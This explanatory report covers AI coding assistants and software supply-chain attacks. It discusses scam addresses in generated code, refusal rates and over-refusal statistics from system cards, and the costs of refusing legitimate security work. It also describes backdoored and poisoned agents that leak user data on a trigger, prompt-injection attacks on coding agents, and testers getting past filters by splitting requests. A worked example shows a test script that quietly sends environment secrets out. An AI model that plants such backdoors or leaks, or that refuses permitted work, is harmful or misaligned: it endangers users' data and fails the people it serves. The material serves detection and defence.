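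Chen and colleagues then built a benchmark, Innoc2Scam-bench, from the 1.2% of the original requests that had produced malicious addresses in all four models. They kept all 1,159 of these that contained no scam address and a random 400 of those that did. Three of the researchers reviewed the requests and removed 182 that asked for information or manual instructions instead of code. That left 1,377 requests, of which 342 contained a scam address or domain.

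About half of the requests concerned cryptocurrency and related services. The rest covered areas such as online shops, finance, collecting data from websites and connecting to outside services.

The researchers gave these requests to seven models released in 2025. In the table, "all requests" is the percentage of the 1,377 requests that produced a program with a malicious address. "Refused" is the percentage blocked by a content filter. "Finished programs" leaves refusals and other incomplete answers out of the total. The last column covers only the 637 requests for which every model finished a program.

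| Model | All requests | Refused | Finished programs | Requests all models finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9 | 40.2 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5 | 22.0 | 1.7 | 24.7 | 25.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3 | 8.4 | 37.8 | 41.4 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4 | 1.3 | 44.1 | 45.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4 | 0.1 | 45.3 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6 | 0.2 | 45.9 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 47.3 | 0.9 | 47.9 | 49.1 |

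The range of 12.9% to 47.3% is far above the 4.24% in the first audit, but this does not mean that the newer models were worse, because Chen and colleagues had selected requests that defeated all four models in that audit. The researchers describe the results as stress-test rates and warn against reading them as the risk in natural use.

A repeat test of GPT-4o shows how much the selection of requests matters. Every request in the benchmark had produced a malicious address from GPT-4o in the original audit, but only 50% did when the researchers tried again on 21 November 2025. They suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model in the meantime. Some decline was likely anyway, because requests chosen for producing a malicious address once will include some that did so partly by chance. The detectors may also have changed their verdicts on some addresses.

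Gemini 2.5 Pro's low rate came largely from refusing 40% of the requests. GPT-5 refused few, but it failed to finish a program for another 126, mostly because it wrote prose instead of code. On the requests that every model finished, the difference between these two models was not statistically significant, but both produced significantly fewer malicious addresses than the other five, so refusals do not fully explain their advantage.

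Leaving the scam address out of the request did not generally make the code safer. DeepSeek V3.1 produced a malicious address for 43% of the requests that mentioned one and 49% of those that did not, while GPT-5's rates were 26% and 21%. Model size had a modest effect. The smallest of three Gemma 3 models had a rate of 35%, compared with about 41% for the two larger ones, but its programs were shorter and more of them contained no web address.

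Chen and colleagues did not report results for test scripts separately. A test of existing code often takes its addresses from the project's settings, so the model has less need to supply them. The risk is probably greater when a developer asks for a test that connects to an unfamiliar service, especially one without official documentation.

### Why filters missed the addresses

The researchers also tried several guardrails, separate filters that check a model's input or output for harmful content. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, used with a safety model, flagged none of the requests and only eight of the more than 3,400 malicious programs, even though the researchers had added the use of scam websites to its list of forbidden content. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of the programs. Llama Guard 3 did best, flagging 8.4% of the programs, but it also flagged 88 of the 1,377 requests, which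 human reviewers had judged to be normal development work.

These filters examined only the text, which does not show who owns an address. When Chen and colleagues connected GPT-4o to a web search and told it to check every address before returning the code, the rate of malicious addresses fell from 50% to 29%. This approach, in which a model looks up material to inform its answer, is called retrieval-augmented generation. Search engines are not designed to detect scams, though, and their results may include the scammers' own documentation.

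Chen and colleagues recommend checking every address with dedicated detectors before the user sees the code, and they knew of no commercial model that did so. Their experiment could not measure how well this would work, because they had used the same detectors to decide which addresses counted as malicious. The 62 sites missing from MetaMask's blocklist show that one blocklist is not enough.

### When someone poisons the training on purpose

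The Pump.fun scammers published false documentation that people could also find, and it is unclear how far they were targeting language models. An attacker can target a model more directly by planting examples in its training data that teach it a harmful response to a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the harmful response.

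In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested this on agents that handled retail and airline customer service or carried out tasks on websites. They studied three ways an attacker could plant the harmful behavior, which was sending the user's personal information or goals to an attacker's server.

In the simplest case, the attacker supplies some of the training examples. A retail agent trained on about 4,000 clean examples and 100 poisoned ones leaked data in 97% of tests that contained the trigger. It did its ordinary work about as well as an agent trained only on clean data.

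The attacker could instead publish a model that already contains the backdoor, for other developers to download and adapt. After further training on thousands of clean examples, the agents still leaked data in more than 90% of triggered tests. This was a severe test, because 25% or 50% of the original training data had been poisoned.

Boisvert and colleagues' third method begins with an indirect prompt injection. Developers often have a strong model perform tasks, then train a cheaper model on the record of its work. If the strong model follows instructions planted in a web page or a tool's output, the record will include the harmful action. The cheaper model can then learn that behavior and repeat it long after the original session. Such training raised the rate at which the cheaper models followed planted instructions from 17% to 100% in customer-service tests and from 41% to about 92%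 in web tests.

Filters performed poorly here as well. Four guardrail models screened the data from the first method, and none caught more than 8% of the poisoned examples. The one that caught the most also flagged 52% of the harmless customer-service examples, which naturally contained addresses and card numbers. When GPT-5 mini judged the agents' actions in real time, it caught every attack in the web tests without a false alarm, but it caught no attacks in the customer-service tests. Sending data to a server is sometimes part of the task, so the judge has to take into account what the user wanted.

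These experiments poisoned the later training that adapts a model to a particular kind of work. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, reports a similar result for the initial training on web text, which is closer to how a scam address would enter a model. Poisoning 0.1% of that text made the largest model tested, with 4 billion parameters, run an attacker's command in about 92% of triggered tests, even after clean training had turned it into a command-line agent. The attack worked better on larger models, although all the models were small by commercial standards.

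In November 2026, Microsoft published two warnings about agents. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned data sets and poisoned copies of models can make coding agents run an attacker's code. The other warning concerns a technique called Lazarus, which needs no training. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that the researchers edited fewer than ten rarely active neurons, the small processing units inside a model. The edited model then responded to a trigger with the attacker's command. In one example, a change of date during a routine task led the agent to download and run outside code.

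Lazarus requires access to the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. An attacker could get that access by breaking into the account or storage system where a company keeps the weights. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. The Pump.fun scam cost a user money and required no access to the model. For someone using a commercial coding assistant, a scam address supplied by accident is therefore the better-documented danger. A deliberate backdoor would be harder to catch, because the attacker could choose a new address that isn't on any blocklist and keep it out of the code until the trigger appears.

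Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can find suspicious edits by examining the weights. But Pogorelec quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, as saying that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights. Ordinary training changes the weights broadly, while a Lazarus edit makes large changes in a few places. Like the checksum comparison that exposed the altered Codecov script, this comparison cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in the original.

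## How often models refuse malicious coding requests, and what refusal costs

Planted instructions and scam addresses can harm users whose requests are innocent, but when the request itself is malicious, the model can refuse it. AI companies report refusal rates in system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a new model. Some of these tests also measure whether models refuse legitimate security work, which can look much like an attack.

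### Anthropic's Claude Code test

Anthropic tests its models on two sets of 61 coding requests each. The malicious set contains requests that break the company's rules, including requests for malware, code that overwhelms a website with traffic, and software that monitors people without their consent. The permitted set mixes harmless requests with dual-use ones, which could help either an attacker or a defender, such as mapping a network or testing a website for weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the model works in Claude Code with the standard tools and receives each request 10 times, for a total of 1,220 runs.

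The refusal rate is the percentage of malicious runs in which the model refused, and the success rate is the percentage of permitted runs in which it helped. A model that refused everything would have a refusal rate of 100% and a success rate of 0%. Anthropic interprets a lower success rate as more over-refusal, although a model can also accept a permitted request and then fail at it.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview refused 96.72% of the malicious requests and completed 92.75% of the permitted ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.94% and completed 97.47%. At these rates, Mythos Preview would fail to refuse about 33 of every 1,000 malicious requests, and Sonnet 4.6 about 191. Mythos Preview would fail to complete about 73 of every 1,000 permitted requests, and Sonnet 4.6 about 25.

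Whenever Sonnet 4.6 read a file, it received a reminder to consider whether the file was malicious. Mythos Preview did not, because Anthropic had found that the reminder made that model no safer. Anthropic reported each model's better score, so this difference probably does not explain Mythos Preview's lead. Part of the lead comes from 12 harder malicious requests that Anthropic had just added. The older models often failed to refuse those that asked for ransomware.

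### Scores from later system cards

Anthropic has since repeated the test on newer models, changing it over time. Each cell below gives the refusal rate, then the success rate, in per cent.

| Model | April 2026 card | June 2026 card | September 2026 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9 / 97.5 | 76.6 / 97.3 | – |
| Opus 4.6 | 83.3 / 93.8 | – | – |
| Mythos Preview | 96.7 / 92.8 | 96.2 / 89.2 | – |
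| Opus 4.8 | – | 95.2 / 94.8 | – |
| Mythos 5 | – | 90.3 / 99.6 | 90.7 / 99.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | – | 92.4 / 91.6 | 90.7 / 96.9 |
| Opus 5 | – | – | 83.6 / 99.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | – | 90.3 / 98.4 |

In the June results, Sonnet 5 refused far more malicious requests than Sonnet 4.6. It also failed on about 85 of every 1,000 permitted requests, compared with 27 for Sonnet 4.6. This rate more than tripled, though Anthropic's card describes the increase in over-refusal as "slight".

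By September, Sonnet 5's failures had dropped to about 31 per 1,000. Anthropic says such shifts in older models' scores come from updates to the test. A shift this large is a good reason to compare models only within the same system card.

Small differences within a card mean little too. Each of the 61 requests accounts for 1.6 percentage points, and repeating a request 10 times adds little information if the model nearly always responds the same way. If the 61 were a random sample of malicious requests, a refusal rate near 90% could be off by seven or eight points in either direction. The test is therefore too small to show whether Mythos 5.1 and Sonnet 5 refuse at different rates.

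A model's rank also depends on the kind of task. Opus 5 had the lowest refusal rate of the four models in the September Claude Code test. But it had the highest rate, 93.75%, in a separate test of 112 harmful tasks on a simulated computer, including surveillance and unauthorised data collection. Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71% of those tasks and Sonnet 5 84.68%.

Anthropic's published examples from the Claude Code test are mostly recognisable kinds of attack, and none is a test script that leaks data. The scores are therefore better evidence about open requests for malware than about a request for a test that uploads its settings somewhere.

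### Safety classifiers around the model

The scores in the table are for models without some of the safeguards that customers encounter. Mythos 5.1, for example, is the same model as Fable 5.1, which Anthropic sells to the public with additional classifiers that filter misuse. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the models that replaced them in November. Organisations must apply to use Mythos.

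When a classifier blocks a request to Fable, an older and less capable model can answer instead. At the launch of Fable 5 in June, Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that average covers all users, and people who do security work probably met the filters more often.

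The filters also seem most active on coding tasks. When the testing company Gray Swan attacked Fable 5.1 with planted instructions, about half of the coding runs fell back to the older Claude Opus 4.8, compared with under 10% for other kinds of task. These runs contained attacks, so they do not measure how often ordinary programming would trigger a fallback.

Anthropic has tightened some filters and loosened others. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocked, in more than 99% of cases, the jailbreak that had prompted the US government to impose export controls on the models. This figure covers one known technique and does not show how well the classifier would handle a new one. With Opus 5, Anthropic relaxed a different rule to let all users search source code for vulnerabilities. It continued to block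 the same search in compiled programs, which attackers do more often because they usually lack the source code.

Outside testers found that the filters blocked requests that stated the goal of an attack but were less effective when the work was divided into smaller requests. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce working attacks on known vulnerabilities. It never got a complete attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In 10 sessions, though, the testers obtained useful pieces by asking for things that Anthropic's rules allow, such as a fix for a vulnerability and a test to verify the fix. Four of those sessions produced a working attack after a less capable model supplied the critical steps.

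### OpenAI's figures for GPT-6

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports refusal rates on harder prompts, which attacker models wrote to get past the safety training of earlier GPT models. On the cybersecurity prompts, GPT-6 Astra refused to give unsafe help 91.5% of the time, compared with 59.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI notes that it expected the older models to score low because the attackers had practised on them. It took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not merely learned to recognise familiar attacks.

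Two cheaper models from the same family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, scored 79.8% and 87.5%. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a tendency to refuse more requests of all kinds, including legitimate ones. A higher refusal rate alone therefore doesn't show that a model has better judgement.

Astra's 91.5% and Mythos 5.1's 90.3% are close by coincidence and do not show that the two models are equally safe. OpenAI tested Astra with prompts that a machine had optimised to get past its safeguards, while Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with a fixed set of requests given to a coding agent.

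OpenAI also measured how much defensive work its safeguards prevent. In one group of tasks, Astra had to write a proof of concept, a small program that shows attackers could exploit a reported weakness. Defenders use these programs to decide which weaknesses to fix first. Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks with ordinary access and 92% with the access OpenAI gives to vetted security teams. For authorised attacks on a client's systems, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%.

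Defenders who have not been vetted therefore get almost no help with such work. The version for vetted users is still restricted, and it fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of cybersecurity requests that went beyond the programme's purpose.

### Why refusal rates from different tests cannot be combined

In their May 2026 review of 13 collections of malicious coding requests, Young and Moody chose not to combine all the published results into one refusal rate for coding models, because they judged that the average would be uninterpretable.

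The collections contain between 100 and 12,662 prompts. Some use single requests, while others spread a task over a conversation or give it to an agent that can act. Some have no formal scheme for classifying harmful code, and others divide it into as many as 13 types of malware. Young and Moody merged these schemes into 22 categories and found that supply-chain attacks were among those with too little coverage. In these attacks, the attacker tampers with code or tools that other people rely on, as in the Codecov and XZ cases. A data-leaking test script submitted to a project would fall into this category.

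Whether a model should refuse differs across the 13 collections. One, from the Scam2Prompt audit, consists of harmless requests that tend to produce scam addresses, so refusing them is a mistake, whereas refusing a request for ransomware is correct. An average across the collections would count both refusals as successes.

Refusal rates also depend on how answers are judged. In some collections a person decided whether an answer was a refusal, in others a language model or another automatic check did, and some makers did not report who decided. An answer that declines to write a virus but explains how one works could count as a refusal under one set of rules and as compliance under another.

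Researchers can check whether judges agree by giving several of them the same answers and calculating Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges each label 90% of answers as refusals. If they assigned those labels at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agreed on 90% of the answers, kappa would be 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Judges can therefore agree on 90% of answers overall and still often disagree about when to use the less common label. None of the 13 collections came with a chance-corrected agreement statistic for its refusal labels.

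Young and Moody recommend using a panel of judge models from different companies, since a model may be biased when it grades answers from models in its own family. They also want researchers to set in advance the rules for including prompts.

RMCBench, a 2024 benchmark later used in the CodeJailbreaker experiments, reported an average refusal rate of 28.71%. This is a useful record of how readily models then wrote malware on request, but it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The gap between this rate and Mythos 5.1's 90.3% does not measure progress, because the prompts, the judges and the tools available to the models all differed.

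### Requests for code and requests for knowledge

Some collections mix requests for information, such as "explain how a keylogger works", with requests for working code, such as "write a keylogger that saves to disk". Young and Moody report that 13 models specialised in coding refused nearly all the harmful knowledge requests but refused matching requests for code much less often. The gap in refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models.

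These figures come from the two researchers' unpublished benchmark, so others cannot yet examine the prompts or the judging. Their direction is plausible, though, because models in the CodeJailbreaker experiments also seldom refused to complete partly written malicious code. Safety training that relies heavily on harmful questions in ordinary language might leave such a gap.

The gap can distort a published score. A model that refuses 95% of knowledge requests and 45% of code requests would score 70% on a collection with equal numbers of each, but 50% on one in which nine out of ten requests were for code. Neither score shows the 45% refusal rate for code, which is the figure a software team needs.

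A test that leaks data has to be runnable code, and a model that explains well why secrets should never leave a CI job may still write a script that sends them out.

### How strict should a model be?

One argument for strict models is that refusing a permitted request usually wastes some of a developer's time, while a successful piece of ransomware can shut down a hospital. Attackers can also keep trying, so some may succeed even when the refusal rate is high. If a model refused 90.3% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 10 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, since a model tends to refuse similar requests for the same reason, and the provider may suspend the account after repeated attempts.

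The case against strictness is that legitimate requests greatly outnumber malicious ones, so a small rise in over-refusal can affect many people. The April scores show how much depends on this ratio. Compared with Sonnet 4.6, Mythos Preview refused 15.78 points more of the malicious requests and completed 4.72 points fewer of the permitted ones. If a fraction *p* of sensitive security requests is malicious, the stricter model is the better choice only when a missed malicious request does more than this many times the harm of a failed permitted one:

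(4.72 / 15.78) × (1 − *p*) / *p*

The threshold is about 2.7 if one request in 10 is malicious, 30 if one in 100 is, and about 300 if one in 1,000 is. Nobody has published the real fraction, and the test requests are not a sample of actual use, so the calculation can't show which model is better. A factor of 300 may well be justified for ransomware. It would be much harder to justify for a script that uploads test results, where honest requests might outnumber malicious ones by thousands to one.

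Opponents of strict refusal also argue that attackers can switch to other models. The Trajectory Labs sessions give this some support, since a weaker model assembled the attacks, and Anthropic expects that such models could have produced comparable results without Fable's help. If so, a stricter Fable would have inconvenienced defenders and barely slowed the attackers. The argument is weaker for work that only the strongest models can do, such as finding unknown flaws in well-protected systems.

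Companies can set different levels of strictness for different users. Vetted access relaxes the rules for users who are more likely to be honest. OpenAI also trained Astra to be stricter with accounts that the company's monitoring flags as risky, refusing most of their dual-use requests. Both measures in effect use a separate estimate of *p* for each group. OpenAI admits that action against whole accounts is "a coarse tool", because its automatic systems may flag valuable defensive work.

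### Planted instructions and scam addresses

A refusal score measures how often a model refuses requests from malicious users. In an indirect prompt injection, the model should instead complete the user's task and ignore the text an attacker planted. Refusing the whole task would protect the user's data, but it would also let an attacker block the task by planting a sentence.

In Anthropic's September figures, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 refused malicious requests at almost the same rate but differed widely in how well they resisted planted instructions. The refusal rate used here for Fable 5.1 was reported for Mythos 5.1, another name for the same model. To test resistance, Gray Swan used an automated attacker to plant instructions in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The attacker succeeded in 0.3% of attempts on Sonnet 5 and 9.26% on Fable 5.1, about 30 times as often. At least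 one attempt worked in 7 of the 40 scenarios for Sonnet 5 and in 31 for Fable 5.1.

These conditions favoured the attacker, which Gray Swan had trained on the same scenarios using earlier Claude models. Another Gray Swan test used 1,804 attacks collected from public competitions, including some that tried to steal private data. Fable 5.1 did better on this test than any earlier Claude model in the comparison. Attackers who made 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time, and 0.3% of the time in coding tasks. Teams worried about planted instructions should therefore look for results against attackers who adapt, as well as against fixed collections of attacks.

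Anthropic's products can also scan the files and web pages an agent reads for text that looks like a planted instruction. With these scans on, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 in the 40 scenarios fell from 9.26% to 2.05%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 18 of them.

Refusal scores are even less relevant to scam addresses that a model learned from its training data, because the requests that produce these addresses are harmless and the model should accept them.

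OpenAI has added a monitor that checks Astra's reasoning and actions, rather than the user's request, for signs of trouble, including unauthorised transfers of sensitive data. The monitor can pause a conversation, but OpenAI warns that it runs alongside the agent, so harm may occur before it intervenes. With a test script, the agent may only write the file, and the data may leave hours later, when a CI job runs the test after the conversation has ended.

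## Finding a hidden channel when reviewing a test script

A careful reviewer can still catch a leak that the model and its provider have missed, ideally before the test runs. The reviewer doesn't need to know who wrote the script or whether anybody meant harm. They only need to ask, for each line, what the test needs, what data the line reads, where that data goes, and whether the test's stated purpose explains it.

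### A price test that reports "diagnostics"

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to test a shop's price calculator. The assistant's script comes with a note that it checks discounts and reports diagnostics. In plain English, it does the following:

1. Load the price calculator.
2. Copy all the machine's environment settings into a list called "context".
3. Choose a price of £100 and a discount of 20%.
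4. Ask the calculator for the final price.
5. Check that the answer is £80.
6. Put the test result and "context" into a report called "diagnostics".
7. Send the report to diagnostics.example.
8. If the sending fails, carry on without an error message.

Internet standards set aside addresses ending in ".example" for illustrations, so nobody can own this one.

Steps 1, 3, 4 and 5 are the actual test. They use the calculator and two invented numbers, and they send nothing anywhere.

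Step 2 has no obvious connection with prices. If the calculator took its currency from an environment setting, the test might need that setting, but it would never need all of them. Copying them all also copies any secrets stored there, such as a database password. The line doesn't contain the word "password", so a search for that word would not find it.

In step 6, the word "diagnostics" describes only part of the report. Someone investigating a failed test might want to know the operating system and Python version, but would have no use for the database password. A reviewer therefore has to check the report's contents as well as its name. The backdoor in Unit 42's simulated attack also had a harmless-sounding name.

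Step 7 sends the report off the machine, although checking a discount requires no network connection. The reviewer should find out who controls the address and whether the project has approved it for test results. The reviewer can also ask why this test sends its own report, since CI services already record which tests pass. Even if the address belongs to the company, the report contains far more than the company needs.

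Step 8 could be innocent. A price test shouldn't fail because a monitoring service is down, and programmers often ignore such errors. But ignoring them here also means that nobody would notice a failed attempt to send the data, as with the altered Codecov uploader.

The script tests the calculator just as well without steps 2, 6, 7 and 8, so the reviewer can remove them without accusing the developer, who may not know they are there. If the team wants diagnostics, the author can name the few values it needs and send them to an approved address.

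Real attacks can be this simple. *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, by Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, describes one against Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects. The attacker changed a script that ran during publishing so that it read a publishing token from the environment and sent it to an outside address. The note attached to the change mentioned only an update to the file.

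### Tracing data from source to sink

In the price test, the environment settings are the source and the web request in step 7 is the sink. A reviewer can trace forwards from the settings to "context", then to "diagnostics" and the outside address. The reviewer can also start at step 7 and trace backwards, checking what the report contains and where each part came from. Tracing backwards is often quicker, because a test may read dozens of values but have only a few lines that can send data out.

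Those few lines include web requests, but a log, a saved build file or a command that starts another program can also be a sink. The tj-actions attack used the log.

The data is harder to trace in a real project, where step 2 might be in a set-up file that all the tests share and step 7 in a helper function written months earlier. A pull request normally shows only the changed lines and a few lines around them, so the reviewer may have to open files that nobody has changed. The reviewer also has to follow the data through any change of format, since a password can still be leaked after the script encodes it or places it in a longer piece of text.

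Reviewers cannot read some test data, such as the deliberately damaged files that hid the XZ backdoor. They can instead ask how the author made the file and try to recreate it.

The same method can find a backdoor if the reviewer traces data in the other direction, from the outside server (the source) to any line that executes what the server sends (the sink). This check would catch Unit 42's backdoor even though its code doesn't refer to a secret.

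Static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, can do much of the tracing. In one common form, taint tracking, the tool marks every value from a chosen source, then marks anything the script calculates from those values, and raises an alert if a marked value reaches a sink. The result depends on which sources and sinks the tool is set up to recognize, and on whether it can follow the data through outside libraries.

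*MalTotal* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to fill some of those gaps. The system first lists sensitive operations such as running commands, opening files and using the network. The model summarises what functions in outside libraries do, so the list can include a function that sends data even if its name is unfamiliar. The system then works backwards from each operation to collect the code that supplies its data, determines whether it runs, or calls it. Finally, a model judges this much shorter extract.

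A pilot study showed why the shorter extract helps. The researchers gave 250 malicious projects in five programming languages to DeepSeek-V3. A quarter were too long for the model to read whole, and it missed 4.1% of the rest. When people picked out the relevant lines, the model could read every sample and missed 0.5%. The pilot included no harmless projects, so the researchers couldn't measure false alarms.

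In the full evaluation, the automatic version had an average F1 score of 93.1%. F1 combines the share of malicious code found with the share of alerts that were correct. Extracting the relevant code cut the cost of checking 2,168 projects from $86.25 to $5.19.

### What other automatic checks catch and miss

Simpler static tools look for fixed patterns. According to *LLM-Enhanced Hierarchical Heterogeneous Graph Representation Learning for Malicious Python Package Detection* (2026), the official malware check at PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, searches installation scripts for known dangerous constructs, such as starting another program or contacting the network. A rule like this would flag step 7 of the price test if the team applied it to test files, but it would not show whether the company had approved the transfer. Lamb and colleagues similarly say that static tools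 in general mostly match known bad patterns and cannot determine intent.

Standard rules may also miss a hidden channel because they are written to detect other problems. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, ran the extended security rules of CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, on 21 pull requests with known security flaws. CodeQL identified none of the flaws and raised one serious alert about something else. Many of the flaws were missing permission checks, which are hard to detect because no particular line of code is wrong. A flow from environment settings to a web request is much easier to detect, and a team can write its own rule for it.

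The easiest check is to list every network call in the test folders. If a project's tests should work offline, each call needs an explanation. The list is less useful if the tests routinely contact services. It also misses calls made inside a library or by another program that the test starts, and data leaked through a log.

A scan for invisible characters can expose instructions hidden in a rules file, or code displayed in a misleading order. The price test would pass this scan because all eight steps are written in visible text.

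Address reputation services can catch an old scam address that a model learned in training, but they may miss a new one or a page on a trusted site, such as the GitHub page in the tj-actions attack. Addresses that imitate a trusted name are also a problem. *From single pull requests to full software packages* (Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues) reports that an AI reviewer at the monitoring company Datadog accepted addresses resembling the company's own. Datadog now extracts every address from a change and compares it with a prepared list of likely imitations. For test scripts, comparing each address with the project's own list of approved services may be more useful than searching for known bad ones.

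Dependency checks examine the outside packages that a test loads. A tool can look up each package in a database of known problems and check whether its name imitates a popular one. Language models are poor at the second task without outside information. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) found that models missed 75% of cases in which a malicious package's name was a near-misspelling of a well-known one, since the code does not show which packages are popular. Databases also lag behind new attacks. In March 2026, attackers put code that stole cloud credentials into litellm, a genuine and widely used package, so a check for imitation names would not have helped. A dependency check would not flag the price test if it used only Python's built-in functions.

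A team can also run the script in an isolated container with fake secrets and no access to real services, and record which files it opens and which addresses it tries to contact. This would reveal the attempt to reach diagnostics.example even if the code were too convoluted to read. HERCULE, a research tool, does something similar for Python packages by installing each one in a container and monitoring its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. Monitoring only the installation misses anything the package does later, when somebody uses it. Any trial run has a similar weakness, because it shows only what the script did under those conditions. If the script encrypts its traffic, the record may show the address but not the data sent.

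### What human reviewers notice

Studies that count review comments suggest that reviewers pay less attention to tests than to product code when the two are submitted together. Two experiments come closer to measuring what people miss, although neither used a test that leaked data.

In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh et al. (2023) gave 30 professional developers three short programming tasks. Ten had a tool that wrote whole pieces of code on request, ten had a tool that completed lines they had started, and ten had no AI tool. Without telling the participants, the researchers had poisoned the model behind both tools so that it suggested insecure code for these tasks. The planted flaws were a fixed encryption key, a weak encryption method, a database query open to attack and an unsafe way of running system commands.

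Developers with the code-writing tool accepted each planted flaw in 70% to 90% of cases, compared with 30% to 40% for those with the line-completion tool. Developers in the line-completion group often began by copying an example from the internet, so the poisoned tool had less influence on their code. The group without a tool generally wrote safer code, but nine of its ten members wrote an unsafe database query.

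Security expertise did not reliably help. Eight of the developers with an AI tool worked in security, and all eight ended up with an insecure encryption key. Most of them knew about the general dangers but said afterwards that they had focused on getting the program to work in the time available. Several developers in the code-writing group checked only that the output was right.

That habit would be just as dangerous with the price test, which gives the right answer and passes. But the planted flaws were weaknesses that someone else would have to exploit, and recognising a bad encryption method takes specialist knowledge, while code that sends every environment setting to a stranger may be easier to recognise. The groups were also small, the model was weak by current standards, and the participants were writing code for an experiment rather than reviewing a colleague's work.

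In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, mostly working software engineers, to review a code change with two security flaws: an error message that wrote users' personal data to a log, and an outdated method of scrambling passwords. Some participants got no special instructions, some were told to look for security problems, and others were also given a security checklist.

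| Instructions | Found the data in the log | Found the weak password method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 | 25 of 41 |
| The same, with a general checklist | 16 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
| The same, with a checklist written for this change | 19 of 41 | 28 of 41 |

The log flaw is the closest of these to a hidden channel, because sensitive data goes somewhere it shouldn't. The only person who found it without prompting worked at a bank that regularly warned its staff about personal data in logs. Others said they had been thinking about the code's structure or readability.

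A single instruction made a large difference, and one is easy to add to a team's review template. The checklists brought no significant further improvement, even the one written for the change. The four questions in the worked example are also a kind of checklist, so their main benefit may be to make reviewers think about where data goes. Even with the instruction, more than half of the reviewers missed the data in the log.

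*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) examined changes to 1,000 leading GitHub projects and found that AI-written code was concentrated in places such as tests, documentation and the code that connects components. Where people reviewed AI-written changes only superficially, the defects AI had introduced stayed in the project longer and spread to more files.

### How well AI reviewers do

AI reviewers can read every test without getting tired, but their results vary a great deal with the model and the instructions. Ryan and colleagues asked 13 models to separate malicious Python packages from safe ones, using 15 combinations of prompt and randomness setting for most of them. The models seldom overlooked malicious packages, but in 51% of these configurations, more than half of the alerts were false. GPT-4.1 had an average F1 score of 0.99 out of 1, while Gemma-3-4B averaged 0.40. Adding a few worked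 examples to the prompt made most of the models much worse. The sample contained only 10 malicious files and 93 safe ones, so each missed malicious file lowered the detection rate by 10 percentage points.

The models were worse at explaining what was wrong with a malicious package. When one contained data exfiltration, they reported it 35% of the time. They also missed 81% of cases where the code suppressed errors, as step 8 of the price test does, because careless programmers also suppress errors. About two-thirds of their reports of suspicious network activity were wrong. Ryan and colleagues recommend using models to choose packages for a person to inspect, but not relying on the models' explanations of what a package does.

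Chen and colleagues tested AI reviewers on pull requests, some with a known security flaw and some with the flaw fully repaired. They compared their own system, PRGuard, with CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer. The table shows how many flawed changes each reviewer blocked, how often it identified the actual flaw, and how many repaired changes it blocked by mistake. CodeRabbit was tested on fewer cases, so the last two rows give the fairest comparison.

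| Reviewer | Flawed changes blocked | Actual flaw identified | Repaired changes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRGuard with GPT-5.5 | 43 of 63 | 54 of 63 | 5 of 50 |
| PRGuard with DeepSeek v4-pro | 49 of 63 | 52 of 63 | 4 of 50 |
| PRGuard with DeepSeek v4-pro, shared cases | 22 of 31 | 22 of 31 | 0 of 6 |
| CodeRabbit, shared cases | 24 of 31 | 16 of 31 | 0 of 6 |

CodeRabbit blocked slightly more of the shared cases than PRGuard but more often gave the wrong reason. A developer might then fix the reported problem, see the block disappear and merge the real flaw. With GPT-5.5, PRGuard identified several flaws but didn't block the change.

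CodeRabbit identified 16 of the 24 flaws whose evidence was in files the pull request changed, but none of the seven that required looking at other files. Seven cases is a small sample, but the result suggests that an AI reviewer could also miss a leak whose set-up and sending steps are in different files. The researchers designed both PRGuard and the test, and an earlier run of PRGuard had found 12 of the 31 shared cases. The figures don't measure how well these systems detect deliberate leaks.

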